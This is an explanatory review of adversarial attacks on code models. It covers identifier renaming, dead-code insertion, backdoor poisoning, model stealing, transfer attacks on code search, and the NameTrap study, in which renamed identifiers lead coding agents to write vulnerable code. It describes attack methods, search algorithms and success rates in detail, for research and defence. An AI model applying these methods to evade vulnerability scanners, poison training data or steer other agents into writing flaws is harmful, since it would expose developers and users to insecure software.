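# Evasion, poisoning and model stealing attacks on code models: strengths and weaknesses compared

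## What code models do and where each attack reaches them

Code models are neural networks that take source code as input or produce it. They range from small classifiers that assign a yes-or-no label to a single function to large language models that write whole programs, and the coding agents that run on them. Programmers use code models to complete and write code, and security teams use them to find flaws and distinguish malicious software from harmless software. Anyone who can deliberately cause such a model to make mistakes may be able to get a flawed program past a scanner or make the model suggest flawed code to other programmers.

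Research on such attacks is young. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, found one paper on the subject from 2018 and 68 in all by August 2024. Six kinds of attack are relevant here. In three, the attacker changes the program given to a trained model by renaming identifiers (the names a programmer chose for variables, functions and classes), inserting dead code (code that never runs, or runs without affecting the result), or restructuring the code while keeping its behaviour. Two more tamper with the training data or the model itself before the model reaches users. In the sixth, model stealing, the attacker queries the target model, without changing it, to copy its behaviour or infer its parameters.

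Most experiments use one of five tasks. In vulnerability detection, the model predicts whether a function contains a security flaw. In clone detection, it predicts whether two pieces of code do the same job. In code search, it ranks pieces of code by how well they fit a query in plain English. In summarization, it generates a sentence that describes a function, and in generation, it produces code from a description or an unfinished program.

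Code models are much less reliable on some of these tasks than on others, even before anyone attacks them. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well three widely used models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, performed before the attacks. All three got 96% to 97% of clone detection cases right, but only 64% to 65% of vulnerability detection cases, where random guessing would get half. Their summaries scored 19 to 20 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one to four words a summary shares with a human-written one.

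### One function, seen as text and as a tree

The following Python function counts the values in a list that exceed a limit. Given the list 3, 8, 12 and the limit 5, it returns 2.

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    count = 0
    for value in values:
        if value > limit: count += 1
    return count
```

Before a code model can process these lines, a tokenizer cuts them into short pieces called tokens, such as `def`, `(`, `count` and `+=`, and replaces each with a number. Keywords and symbols are few, but programmers can invent unlimited names, so tokenizers often split rare names into common fragments; `count_above` may become `count`, `_` and `above`. The names are arbitrary in Python, so changing them consistently doesn't affect what the function does, but they carry a good deal of information about its purpose. A person could guess what the function does from the words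 "count", "above", "values" and "limit" alone, and a model can learn the same shortcut in training.

Python works from a program's abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how the parts of the program nest inside one another. This one has the function definition at the top, with the two parameters and three statements (the assignment, the loop and the return) below it. The loop contains the `if`, which contains a comparison and an increment. The tree omits spacing and comments. Some code models take the tree, or a graph derived from it, as input. CodeBERT takes the sequence of tokens, and GraphCodeBERT, which builds on CodeBERT, adds a record of which variables get their values from which others.

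The three changes to the input alter this tree in different places. Renaming `count` changes only labels and keeps the tree's shape. Inserting a line of dead code adds a branch. Rewriting the `for` loop as a `while` loop, or `value > limit` as `limit < value`, rearranges the tree's interior. A model that uses the tree's structure would probably withstand new names better than new branches, but this is an untested guess.

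### From training data to use

*Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that most code models learn from open-source platforms, mainly GitHub and Stack Overflow, where users contribute the content. In pre-training, developers hide tokens in a very large body of this code and train the network to guess them. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples with answers for one task. For a vulnerability detector, these examples are functions that people have marked as vulnerable or safe. The developers then either publish the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) for others to download, or keep the weights on a server and answer queries through an interface. Finally, users submit their own code for the model to check.

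| Attack | Where it reaches the model | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming identifiers | Use | Control of the submitted program, and usually queries to the model to find a change that works |
| Inserting dead code | Use | The same |
| Restructuring code | Use | The same |
| Poisoning the training data | Data collection | A way to place examples where developers will collect them |
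| Poisoning the model | Training or release | Control of the training process or of the weights |
| Stealing the model | Use | Queries to the interface |

The first three are evasion attacks: they change the input to a finished model and never touch the model.

To poison a code model, an attacker only has to publish code and wait for the model's developers to collect it as training data. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) describes a threat model in which the attacker needs no access to the victim's private data, training infrastructure or model parameters. However, the attacker can't be sure that the developers will collect the planted examples.

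Poisoners usually want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. With code models, attackers can avoid having to control the input. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, describe triggers made of patterns programmers type anyway, such as common file operations, so the victim supplies the trigger.

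Papers define model poisoning differently. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who manipulates the training process, training the model on clean and poisoned examples together so that it behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models*, Pan, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who edits the model's parameters or structure after training, which may make it fail on clean inputs too. The term covers both here, but an attack that causes failures on clean inputs is much easier to notice. Timing also matters because, as Yang and colleagues explain, an attacker who poisons a model during pre-training does not know which task the victim will later fine-tune it for.

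Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's error. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights or gradients. Of the 40 papers on evasion that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 33 study the black-box case.

That term covers a wide range of assumptions, some of which favour the attacker. In the classification tasks of Duan and colleagues, the attacker sees the model's confidence in each answer, and the search also uses the benchmark's correct labels. They describe their purpose as testing robustness under controlled conditions rather than beating a live service. An attacker has much less information to guide the search when an assistant returns only text. One option is to use a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, in place of the target.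 A stolen copy of the target can serve as the surrogate, so model stealing can be a first step towards evasion.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example, in the general definition of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), is an input that someone has designed to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. Code needs two further conditions. In the formulation of Pan and colleagues, lightly rearranged, a program $x'$ is an adversarial example for a program $x$ with correct label $y$ if

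$$x' \in \alpha, \qquad E(i \mid x') = E(i \mid x)\ \text{ for every } i \in I, \qquad \arg\max f(x') \neq y.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the set of programs that obey the rules of the language, $I$ is the set of all valid inputs, $E(i \mid x)$ is the output of program $x$ on input $i$, and $\arg\max f(x')$ is the label that the model $f$ scores highest. Together, the conditions require that $x'$ has valid syntax, that it produces the same output as $x$ on every valid input, and that $f$ predicts the wrong label for it.

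Suppose an attacker changes `count` to `total` throughout the body of the example function. The function still returns 2 for the list above and the right number for any other list. If a model classified the original as safe but the renamed version as vulnerable, the renamed version would be an adversarial example. If the attacker changed the name only in the second line, the syntax would still be valid but the function would crash when run, so it would meet the first condition but not the second.

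The second condition is the hard one because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, as *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) points out. Researchers therefore try to build edits that are safe by design. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) only renames variables and adds dead code because an attacker can do both without analysing the program, whereas even swapping two statements requires proof that neither depends on the other. Seven years later, Duan and colleagues let a language model rewrite blocks of code, and they state that they "do not claim formal semantic equivalence". Most of their benchmark programs are isolated snippets rather than complete projects. They ran the altered programs only for an executable subset of one task, and relied elsewhere on static checks, similarity scores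 and human judgement. A paper's claim that its changes preserve behaviour can therefore mean anything from a near-guarantee to a reasonable presumption.

*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) uses a looser standard, requiring only that a change preserve the correct answer to the task at hand. Setting `count` to 1 instead of 0 in the example would make the function return wrong totals, but `count` would still hold an integer, so a model that predicts variable types should give the same answer. The difference between the two standards can be more awkward for vulnerability detection, because an edit that happens to remove the flaw also changes the correct answer, and a model that then labels the code "safe" is correct.

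Much of this field's vocabulary comes from work on images, where the attacker's problem is simpler. An image is a grid of brightness values, and an attacker can change thousands of them by amounts too small to see. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can apply gradient methods directly to such continuous data. Code is discrete, with nothing halfway between `count` and `total`, and a single stray character can stop a program from running. For the same reason, code has no good counterpart to the distance between pixel values, the usual measure of an image attack. Pan and colleagues say that researchers on code instead check whether the result compiles and still does its job.

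A reviewer can read every changed character in source code, so an attacker cannot hide the edit. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* therefore requires changes to be plausible, rather than invisible as in image research, and rules out junk code and syntax that normal developers would not write.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the model must give the answer the attacker chose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives malware detection as an example where the direction of the error matters, because a defender may worry only about malicious programs being classified as benign, though benchmarks often count errors in both directions.

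### The measures, and two meanings of 90%

The headline number in nearly every paper is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. For an evasion attack on a classifier, only the programs that the model originally got right are in the count:

$$\frac{\text{programs answered correctly at first, then wrongly after the attack}}{\text{programs answered correctly at first}}$$

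This matters when the model is weak. CodeBERT gave the right answer on 1,742 of the 2,732 test functions that Duan and colleagues used for vulnerability detection. An attack with a 90% success rate would beat it on about 1,570 functions, or 57% of the test set. (Duan and colleagues name the Juliet suite as the source, yet their training, validation and test sets add up to 27,318 functions, exactly the size Pan and colleagues give for Devign, another benchmark. I would not lean hard on the name.)

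By convention, an attack on a summarization model succeeds when the summary's BLEU-4 score falls to zero, so an attack can count as successful even if the summary is still correct but worded differently. Wrong labels cause a similar problem in classification. She et al. cite a study of three vulnerability datasets in which up to nearly 30% of the labels were doubtful. When a label is wrong, an attack that flips the model's answer corrects it but still counts as a success.

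For a backdoor, Chen and colleagues define the rate differently. Write $M$ for a clean model, $M'$ for the poisoned one, $C$ for a clean input and $C'$ for the same input with the trigger added. The success rate is

$$\frac{|\{C : M'(C') = y_{\text{target}} \text{ and } M(C) \neq y_{\text{target}}\}|}{|\{C\}|}.$$

The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the trigger turns into the attacker's chosen answer. On a balanced yes-or-no task, about half the inputs get that answer even without the trigger, so this definition, taken literally, would cap the rate near 50%. Studies that report higher figures must leave those inputs out of the denominator.

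Suppose an attacker wants to get 100 vulnerable functions past a detector that catches all of them. An evasion attack with a 90% success rate gets 90 through, but each needs its own altered version, found by a separate search that may take hundreds of queries. The success rate also depends on how long the attacker is willing to search. A backdoor with a 90% success rate also gets 90 through, but the attacker only has to add the trigger to each function and submit it once. The same trigger should also work on functions not yet written. However, the attacker must have had access to the training data or the model beforehand, and the trigger is useless against a detector that was not poisoned. Ranking the two attacks by these percentages makes little sense, because the first measures how often a search finds a weakness and the second measures how reliably a planted weakness works.

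Queries and running time measure how much work an evasion attack takes. Duan and colleagues divide all queries to the target model by the number of programs attacked, including failures, whereas Chen and colleagues average over successful attacks only. If half of all attacks succeed after 100 queries and the rest give up after 1,000, the first method gives an average of 550 queries and the second gives 100. Running time also includes work that neither query count covers, such as the calls Duan and colleagues make to a separate language model for candidate edits.

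For poisoning, the corresponding measure of the attacker's effort is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker planted. Yang et al. put the realistic ceiling at 5% and note that some published attacks exceed it. A poisoned model must also keep its performance on clean inputs, or its owner will become suspicious. But performance on clean inputs can itself be misleading. She et al. describe vulnerability detectors whose F1 scores (which account for both missed flaws and false alarms) fell from above 90% on balanced data to about 18% on a realistic set where only 6% of the functions were vulnerable.

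Transfer means success against a model other than the one the attack was built on. It determines whether practicing on a surrogate is worthwhile for an attacker without access to the target.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Even a small rate can mean many wrongly flagged items in a large dataset. If 1% of 100,000 training examples are poisoned, a detector with a 10% false positive rate throws out 9,900 harmless examples to catch at most 1,000 poisoned ones.

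### A published scorecard

A survey by Pan and colleagues, published in the Chinese journal *Acta Automatica Sinica* in April 2026, ends its account of the attacks with a table of their advantages and shortcomings. Here are one advantage and one shortcoming of each attack, in translation.

| Attack | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming identifiers | Efficient to generate and transfers well | Struggles against models that capture code structure fully |
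| Inserting dead code | Easy to automate | Models easily recognise fixed templates |
| Restructuring code | Well concealed | Complex, with behaviour that is hard to control |
| Poisoning the training data | Stealthy and simple to carry out | Unstable triggers, and a spread that is hard to control |
| Poisoning the model | Very stealthy, and needs no training data | Costly to make, and hard to transfer |
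| Stealing the model | Needs no inside information | Many queries at high cost, for a copy of limited accuracy |

The table contains no measurements, so its claims still need to be tested by experiment. Some of the listed weaknesses are also not weaknesses for the attacker. Pan and colleagues list high stealth as a strength of model poisoning and "hard to detect" as a weakness, but these are the same property, which is a drawback only for a defender. They also list the lack of evaluation standards as a weakness of data poisoning, though this is a problem for researchers rather than attackers.

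The paper's text contradicts its table in places. The table lists data poisoning as stealthy and simple, but the discussion just before it describes poisoning as requiring a deep understanding of the target model, and most current triggers as easy to recognise. The table also lists low running costs as a strength of evasion, while a later section identifies the number of queries it takes as an open problem.

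The evidence behind the rows is also uneven. Of the seven studies Pan and colleagues tabulate under model stealing, only one concerns code tasks; the others cover areas such as recommendation systems and general text generation. Even where there are many studies of code, they rely heavily on a few small models. In the review by Chen and colleagues, CodeBERT, which dates from 2020, appears in 24 studies and GPT-4 in one. A September 2026 paper by Duan and colleagues still uses CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5.

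## Renaming identifiers

Renaming identifiers is the most common way to attack a code model, according to Pan and colleagues. The attacker lists the names that can safely be changed, collects candidate replacements for each, searches for a combination that misleads the model, and replaces every occurrence of the old names. The published attacks differ mostly in where the candidates come from and how the search works.

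### Which names can change, and to what

An attacker first parses the program to find each name and its scope, the part of the program where the name is valid. In the example function `count_above`, the variables `count` and `value` exist only inside the function, so nothing outside depends on their names. The parameters are less safe to rename because Python lets callers refer to them by name. A call such as `count_above(values=scores, limit=5)` would fail if the attacker renamed `limit`. Renaming the function itself breaks every call to it, unless the attacker can edit those calls too.

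The replacement must change every occurrence of a name in the same way and must never make two different names the same. If an attacker renames `count` to `value`, which the function already uses, the syntax stays valid and the tree keeps its shape, but the loop now overwrites the running total. For the list 3, 8, 12 and the limit 5, the function returns 13 instead of 2.

The choice of candidate names determines how odd the renamed code looks. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) describe a short C function that checks whether a buffer is empty. An older attack, MHM, misleads the model by renaming the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, picked at random from a large fixed list. Their own attack, ALERT, misleads it by renaming the variable to `queue`. The difference matters if a person reads the code before it is used. They cite a study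 of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or breaches of coding conventions.

To rename an identifier, ALERT uses CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT to predict which other tokens would fit each position in the name, and joins them into whole names. It keeps the few whose embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents them, are closest to the old name's, then drops any that the language doesn't allow as names. Human judges gave ALERT's programs an average of 3.95 and MHM's 2.18 on a scale from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural).

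Other attacks take candidate names from existing programs. The attack in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) takes them from selected reference programs and prefers those closest in meaning to the originals. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) attacks models that write code comments by gathering a very large set of names and keeping only the nearest few for each identifier. Duan and colleagues collect names from the programs least similar to the one under attack, to make the names more misleading, and then keep those most similar to the original names, to make them more plausible.

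### Searching for a combination

If three names can change and each has 30 candidates, trying every combination takes 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 queries to the model. A greedy search takes at most 180, and fewer if the model errs along the way. The attacker tries all 90 single renamings and keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct answer, then tries the 60 candidates for the other two names, then the 30 for the last. However, a greedy search can miss two renamings that mislead the model together but have little effect alone.

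MHM, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, searches at random instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, adapted it from a standard method of statistical sampling. It picks a variable, picks a replacement, queries the model, and decides whether to keep the change. Pan and colleagues give the rule for that decision as

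$$a^*(x' \mid x) \approx \frac{1 - f(x')[y]}{1 - f(x)[y]},$$

where $x$ is the current program, $x'$ is the program after the proposed renaming, and $f(x)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label $y$. (The full rule also includes the chances of picking each name, which roughly cancel out.) If the ratio is 1 or more, MHM keeps the change. If it is lower, MHM keeps the change with that probability.

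For example, if the model is 90% sure of the correct label, a renaming that lowers this to 80% gives a ratio of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, so MHM keeps it. A renaming that raises it to 95% gives 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, so MHM keeps it half the time. Accepting some bad steps lets the search leave dead ends where a greedy search would stop, but it also uses queries on names that do not help.

CARROT, a later framework, replaces much of this luck with gradients. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* explains the idea behind gradient attacks: training holds the input fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, while the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. CARROT scores a candidate name $t$ as a replacement for the current name $s$ by

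$$\text{Score}(t, s \mid x) = \frac{e(t) - e(s)}{\lVert e(t) - e(s) \rVert_2} \cdot \frac{\partial L(y, f(x))}{\partial e(s)}.$$

Here $e(\cdot)$ is the embedding of a name and $L$ is the model's error on the correct label. The first factor is the direction from the old name to the new one, and the second, the gradient, is the direction in which the error grows fastest. The score is high when the two point the same way. An attacker can score thousands of candidates without running the model on each, but needs white-box access to get the gradient. The score is an estimate based on the slope at the old name, so the attacker still has to test the best candidates on the model.

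ALERT works without gradients. It ranks the variables by how much they affect the model's answer and then, in that order, replaces each with the candidate name that reduces the model's confidence most. In the example with three names, this takes about 90 queries plus those needed for the ranking, because ALERT doesn't retry the remaining names after every change. If this greedy pass fails, ALERT uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of renamed programs and repeatedly combines and alters the best of them.

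To compare the searches fairly, Yang and colleagues made MHM choose from ALERT's natural candidates. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | CodeBERT, MHM | CodeBERT, ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, MHM | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.7 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 77.0 |
| Clone detection | 20.1 | 27.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Authorship attribution (who wrote the code) | 19.3 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 61.5 |

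ALERT won every comparison, but a year later *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) measured an average rate of only 20.32% for it over three tasks and described both its effectiveness and its efficiency as limited.

ITGen, which Huang, Sun and Yan presented in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025), tries to reduce the number of queries. A greedy search uses little from a failed attempt beyond the fact that it failed, whereas ITGen uses the model's responses to failed attempts to predict which combinations are worth trying next, so it can skip many of the others.

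### Making a search engine find the wrong code

All these searches query the target repeatedly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, avoid this by running the whole search on a small model of their own and using the result against larger ones. They attack code search systems, which usually compute an embedding for every snippet in advance, compute another for the programmer's query, and rank the snippets by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The attacker wants an irrelevant and possibly malicious snippet to rank near the top.

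The surrogate is CodeT5+, an open model with 110 million parameters. For each token $t$ in a name, the attack estimates how much a replacement $t'$ would raise the similarity between snippet and query:

$$\text{influence}(t, t') = (e_{t'} - e_t)^\top \sum_{i \in P_t} \nabla_i.$$

$P_t$ is the set of places where the token occurs in that name, and $\nabla_i$ is the gradient of the similarity at place $i$. The formula sums over these places because one renaming changes the program in several places at once. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* had already pointed out this advantage.

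Unlike CARROT's formula, the influence formula does not divide by the distance between the two embeddings, which can reverse the ranking. For example, with a gradient of (2, 0), two candidates might lie (3, 4) and (1, 0) away from the current token. CARROT's formula scores them 1.2 and 2, ranking the nearer one first, while the influence formula scores them 6 and 2, ranking the farther one first. The farther candidate has a larger estimated gain, but an estimate based on the slope is less reliable over a longer step.

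The attack adds a small bonus for tokens that resemble a word in the query. Its style filter requires a new name to have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one, so that `create_table` doesn't turn into an unbroken string. The attack runs for five rounds and keeps the best version.

Wang and colleagues then tested the renamed snippets on three other embedding models. OASIS has 1.5 billion parameters, Nomic-embed-code has 7 billion, and Voyage-code-3 is a closed commercial model. The table gives results for CosQA, a set of 500 Python snippets with one query each. Similarities are multiplied by 100. The "gap" is the average difference in similarity to the query between correct and irrelevant code, which is roughly how much the attack has to change the similarity. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct snippet, as a percentage.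 It is 100 if the correct snippet always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second.

| Model | Gap | Average rise from the attack | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (surrogate) | 33.6 | 38.9 | 74.1 | 1.8 |
| OASIS | 21.4 | 18.2 | 80.6 | 6.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.8 | 39.3 | 83.0 | 6.0 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 87.1 | 9.5 |

The similarity rose for about 99% of the snippets on all four models. OASIS fared no better than the rest in the rankings, although its developers had trained it on wrong answers that share keywords with the query. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact query. When Wang and colleagues reworded the queries so that about 41% of the words were new, the average rise on Voyage-code-3 was still 25.2, down from 27.1.

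These losses come from a setting that favours the attacker. Each query had its own pool of 500 snippets, about 50 of them aimed at that query. With only five aimed snippets, the share of queries for which Voyage-code-3 ranked the correct snippet first still fell by 58.8 percentage points. On CLARC, a C++ benchmark, even the full attack did much less harm. Voyage-code-3's MRR fell from 86.9 to 61.3, because the average rise covered only about 40% of the gap.

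In a more realistic test, 20 queries shared one collection of 500 snippets, with one attacked snippet aimed at each query. The MRR of OASIS fell by 11.9 points and that of Nomic-embed-code by 14.4, but the correct snippet stayed in the top five as often as before. An attacker in this setting can often outrank the correct snippet but can't push it far down the results. That may be enough if the programmer, or a coding assistant, takes the first result.

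The transferred attack needs far fewer calls to the model. For 1,000 pairs of query and snippet, CodeAttack, a black-box attack from 2023, made about 10.8 million calls to Voyage-code-3 and raised the similarity by 5.2. The transferred attack made 1,000 calls, one per pair, and raised it by 28.0. CodeAttack was at a disadvantage because it was designed for classification and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to search, but that probably doesn't explain a roughly 10,000-fold difference in calls.

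### Plausible names work better on language models

Wang and colleagues also tried the snippets on two general language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had to pick the function that matched a description from a set of candidates. Replacing just two of the wrong candidates with renamed versions lowered average accuracy over five programming languages from 94.6% to 77.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 95.0% to 78.0% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The largest fall was on C++, where GPT-5.4-mini went from 92% to 70%.

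Without the style filter, the attack lost most of its effect on the two models, which recovered to 90.4% and 91.4%, but the attack on the embedding models became very slightly stronger. Wang and colleagues think that incoherent names are less likely to mislead the language models. Against these two models, the more natural names were also more effective, whereas *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* had treated naturalness as a trade-off against the attack's success rate.

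Retraining gave only partial protection. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+ with attacked snippets as examples of wrong answers. The old attacks then lowered the similarity instead of raising it, but the model's MRR fell from 72.4 to 34.1. Mixing in ordinary training data brought the MRR back to 72.3, and the old attacks raised the similarity by only 4.0, compared with 39.9 before retraining. However, when the researchers generated new attacks against the retrained model, the similarity rose by 34.7, so the mixed training had mostly taught the model to resist the particular snippets made for the original model.

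This attack is a form of evasion, but it sits close to poisoning, because the attacker can't simply submit the renamed code, as with a vulnerability detector, and has to get it into the search index. Wang and colleagues suggest fraudulent repositories, malicious commits and compromised maintainers as ways in, and a poisoner could use the same ones to reach training data. The clean-up is easier, though. Deleting the snippet from the index ends the attack, whereas a poisoned model keeps what it has learned. (Renamed identifiers can also serve as backdoor triggers, as the survey by Yang and colleagues describes, but those work through training.)

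### Names that lead coding agents to write flaws

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) uses renaming for a different purpose, to make coding agents write unsafe code. These agents read files, run commands and edit code with little supervision. The attacker takes an unfinished Python file from a public project, changes only its names, and publishes it. The published file contains no flaw or hidden instruction. Someone else's agent introduces a flaw when it completes the file, because the new names make an unsafe shortcut look normal there, for example by implying that incoming data has already been checked. The attack exploits the agent's tendency to follow the conventions of the surrounding code, which is usually what a programmer wants.

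The attacker needs only their own agent, which renames the identifiers in a file to suit one of four kinds of flaw, such as running untrusted commands or using weak cryptography. A fresh session then completes a copy of the file, and two standard scanners check the completed copy for the flaw. If they don't find it, the agent renames further, up to ten times. The attacker then publishes the renamed file without the completion.

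Chang and colleagues compared these chosen names with random names and neutral ones in six agents, all running the mid-sized model Qwen-3.5-27B. The table gives the percentage of completions that contained the intended flaw, excluding those the scanners could not read.

| Agent | Chosen names | Random names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 56.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| OpenCode | 30.8 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
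| mini-swe-agent | 26.7 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Claude Code | 25.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Codex | 24.7 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| OpenHands | 23.4 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| Average | 31.1 | 11.8 | 6.6 |

The original files have a rate of zero only because Chang and colleagues discarded any file that produced a flaw in ten completions. If an agent writes the flaw in a file 5% of the time, that file still has about a 60% chance of producing ten clean completions. Some of the 6.6% for neutral names may therefore be flaws that would have appeared without renaming, so neutral names are a better baseline than zero.

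The 31.1% also covers only files whose chosen names had already produced the flaw once in the attacker's own test, with the same agent and model. It's a fair estimate of what a published file would do to a victim with that setup, but not of how often the attack works on a file picked at random. The same scanners guided the renaming and measured the outcome, and a scanner's warning doesn't prove that the code is exploitable.

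Results varied just as much with the model. Across ten models in three of the agents, the average was 22.3% of all completions. Rates ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini to 75.0% for Gemma-4-31B, both in OpenCode. Gemma-4-31B reached only 30.0% in Claude Code and 11.8% in Codex, so the risk depends on both the agent and the model. None of the ten is a leading company's largest model, and the rates for those could be quite different.

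Telling the agent to avoid security flaws barely helped. The average rate fell from 22.3% to 19.2%, but it rose in 15 of the 30 agent-model combinations. Seven security analysers found none of the intended flaws in the published files because the flaws weren't there yet. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning what the agent writes instead.

### Checking the scorecard

Pan and colleagues wrote that renaming is efficient and transfers well, but that it offers little variety and works less well against models that fully capture a program's structure.

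The efficiency of renaming depends on where the search runs. Using a surrogate, Wang and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial snippets in about eight hours on one graphics card, or roughly three seconds each. Among searches that have to query the target, Pan and colleagues single out MHM and ALERT as inefficient because they query so often. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, also list among the problems of earlier attacks that checking candidates takes many resources. Their own attack uses the results of past attempts to pick the next names to test.

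Evidence from code search strongly supports the claim about transfer, though nobody knows exactly why attacks transfer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data, but too few developers publish theirs to check. A shared tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, because CodeT5+ tokenizes code differently from the other three models and its snippets still misled them.

Transfer is less consistent with coding agents. Chang and colleagues built files with one model, had another complete them, and checked the completions for flaws that let an attacker run commands. At least one completion had such a flaw in 171 of 261 pairs of models, but that is a lenient test. Some files worked more often on other models than on the one used to build them. One that GPT-5.4-mini helped build in Codex worked 10% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 85% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Other files did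 not transfer at all. The success rates of MHM and ALERT don't measure transfer, because each attack searched on the same model it targeted.

The shortage of replacement names, which Zhang and colleagues also list as a weakness of earlier attacks, comes largely from the attackers' own restrictions. Wang and colleagues' search can choose from about 15,000 tokens on CodeT5+, even with the style filter on, while ALERT keeps only a few names per variable so that they look natural. Short functions do limit the attack, because they may contain only one or two names to change. Renaming also can't affect a model that ignores names.

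The evidence is mixed on whether using code structure makes a model more resistant to renaming. GraphCodeBERT takes into account how values pass between variables, and in clone detection it resisted renaming better than CodeBERT. ALERT succeeded 8.0% of the time against GraphCodeBERT and 27.8% against CodeBERT. In vulnerability detection and authorship attribution, however, ALERT succeeded far more often against GraphCodeBERT than against CodeBERT. GraphCodeBERT still takes every name as input, and using structure evidently doesn't stop a model from relying on names too.

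Some developers replace every identifier with a standard placeholder before the code reaches the model, so renaming identifiers doesn't change the model's input. Chen and colleagues cite the ability to attack such models as an advantage of another method, AdVulCode, over ALERT. Placeholders are poorly suited to models that summarize code or match it to English queries, because these models can hardly do without the original names.

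## Inserting code that does nothing

Replacing names with placeholders doesn't stop an attacker who adds dead code or comments instead of changing names. Pan and colleagues expect insertion to work best against models that depend little on identifiers and capture structure poorly.

### Four kinds of insertion

Here is the example function with one insertion of each kind.

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
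    # Return the sum of the values.
    count = 0
    spare = 7
    for value in values:
        if value > limit: count += 1
        value * 2
    if count < 0:
        count = sum(values)
    return count
```

The comment is false, but Python ignores comments. Nothing uses the variable `spare`. The line `value * 2` computes a number and discards it. The branch under `if count < 0` never runs, because `count` starts at 0 and only increases. Given the list 3, 8, 12 and the limit 5, the function still returns 2.

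Pan and colleagues also list empty statements and loops that never start. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes a test of vulnerability detectors that inserts unreachable blocks. The test also inserts extra spaces and line breaks, which add no code.

Inserting code can break a program even though, unlike renaming, it leaves the original lines unchanged. In Python, assigning to a name anywhere in a function makes that name local to the whole function, even if the assignment never runs. If a function calls `len`, adding an unreachable line that assigns to `len` makes the call crash. Print statements are a milder problem because they only add to the program's output. Several papers treat them as harmless, but they don't strictly preserve behaviour.

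### Where to insert, and what

*Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) separates the attacker's choice of where to change the program from the choice of what change to make, and solves for both. The attack mixes insertion with renaming, so a "site" that the attacker could change may be a gap between lines or an existing name. The attacker may change at most $k$ sites.

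The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has a 1 for each site the attacker changes and a 0 for each of the others, and $\mathbf{u}$ holds the new token for each site. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the original program, the changed program is

$$\mathcal{P}' = (\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathcal{P} + \mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{z} \le k, \quad \mathbf{z} \in \{0,1\}^n.$$

There are too many combinations to try them all. With 20 sites, five changes and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are 15,504 ways to choose the sites and, for each choice, $10^{15}$ ways to fill them.

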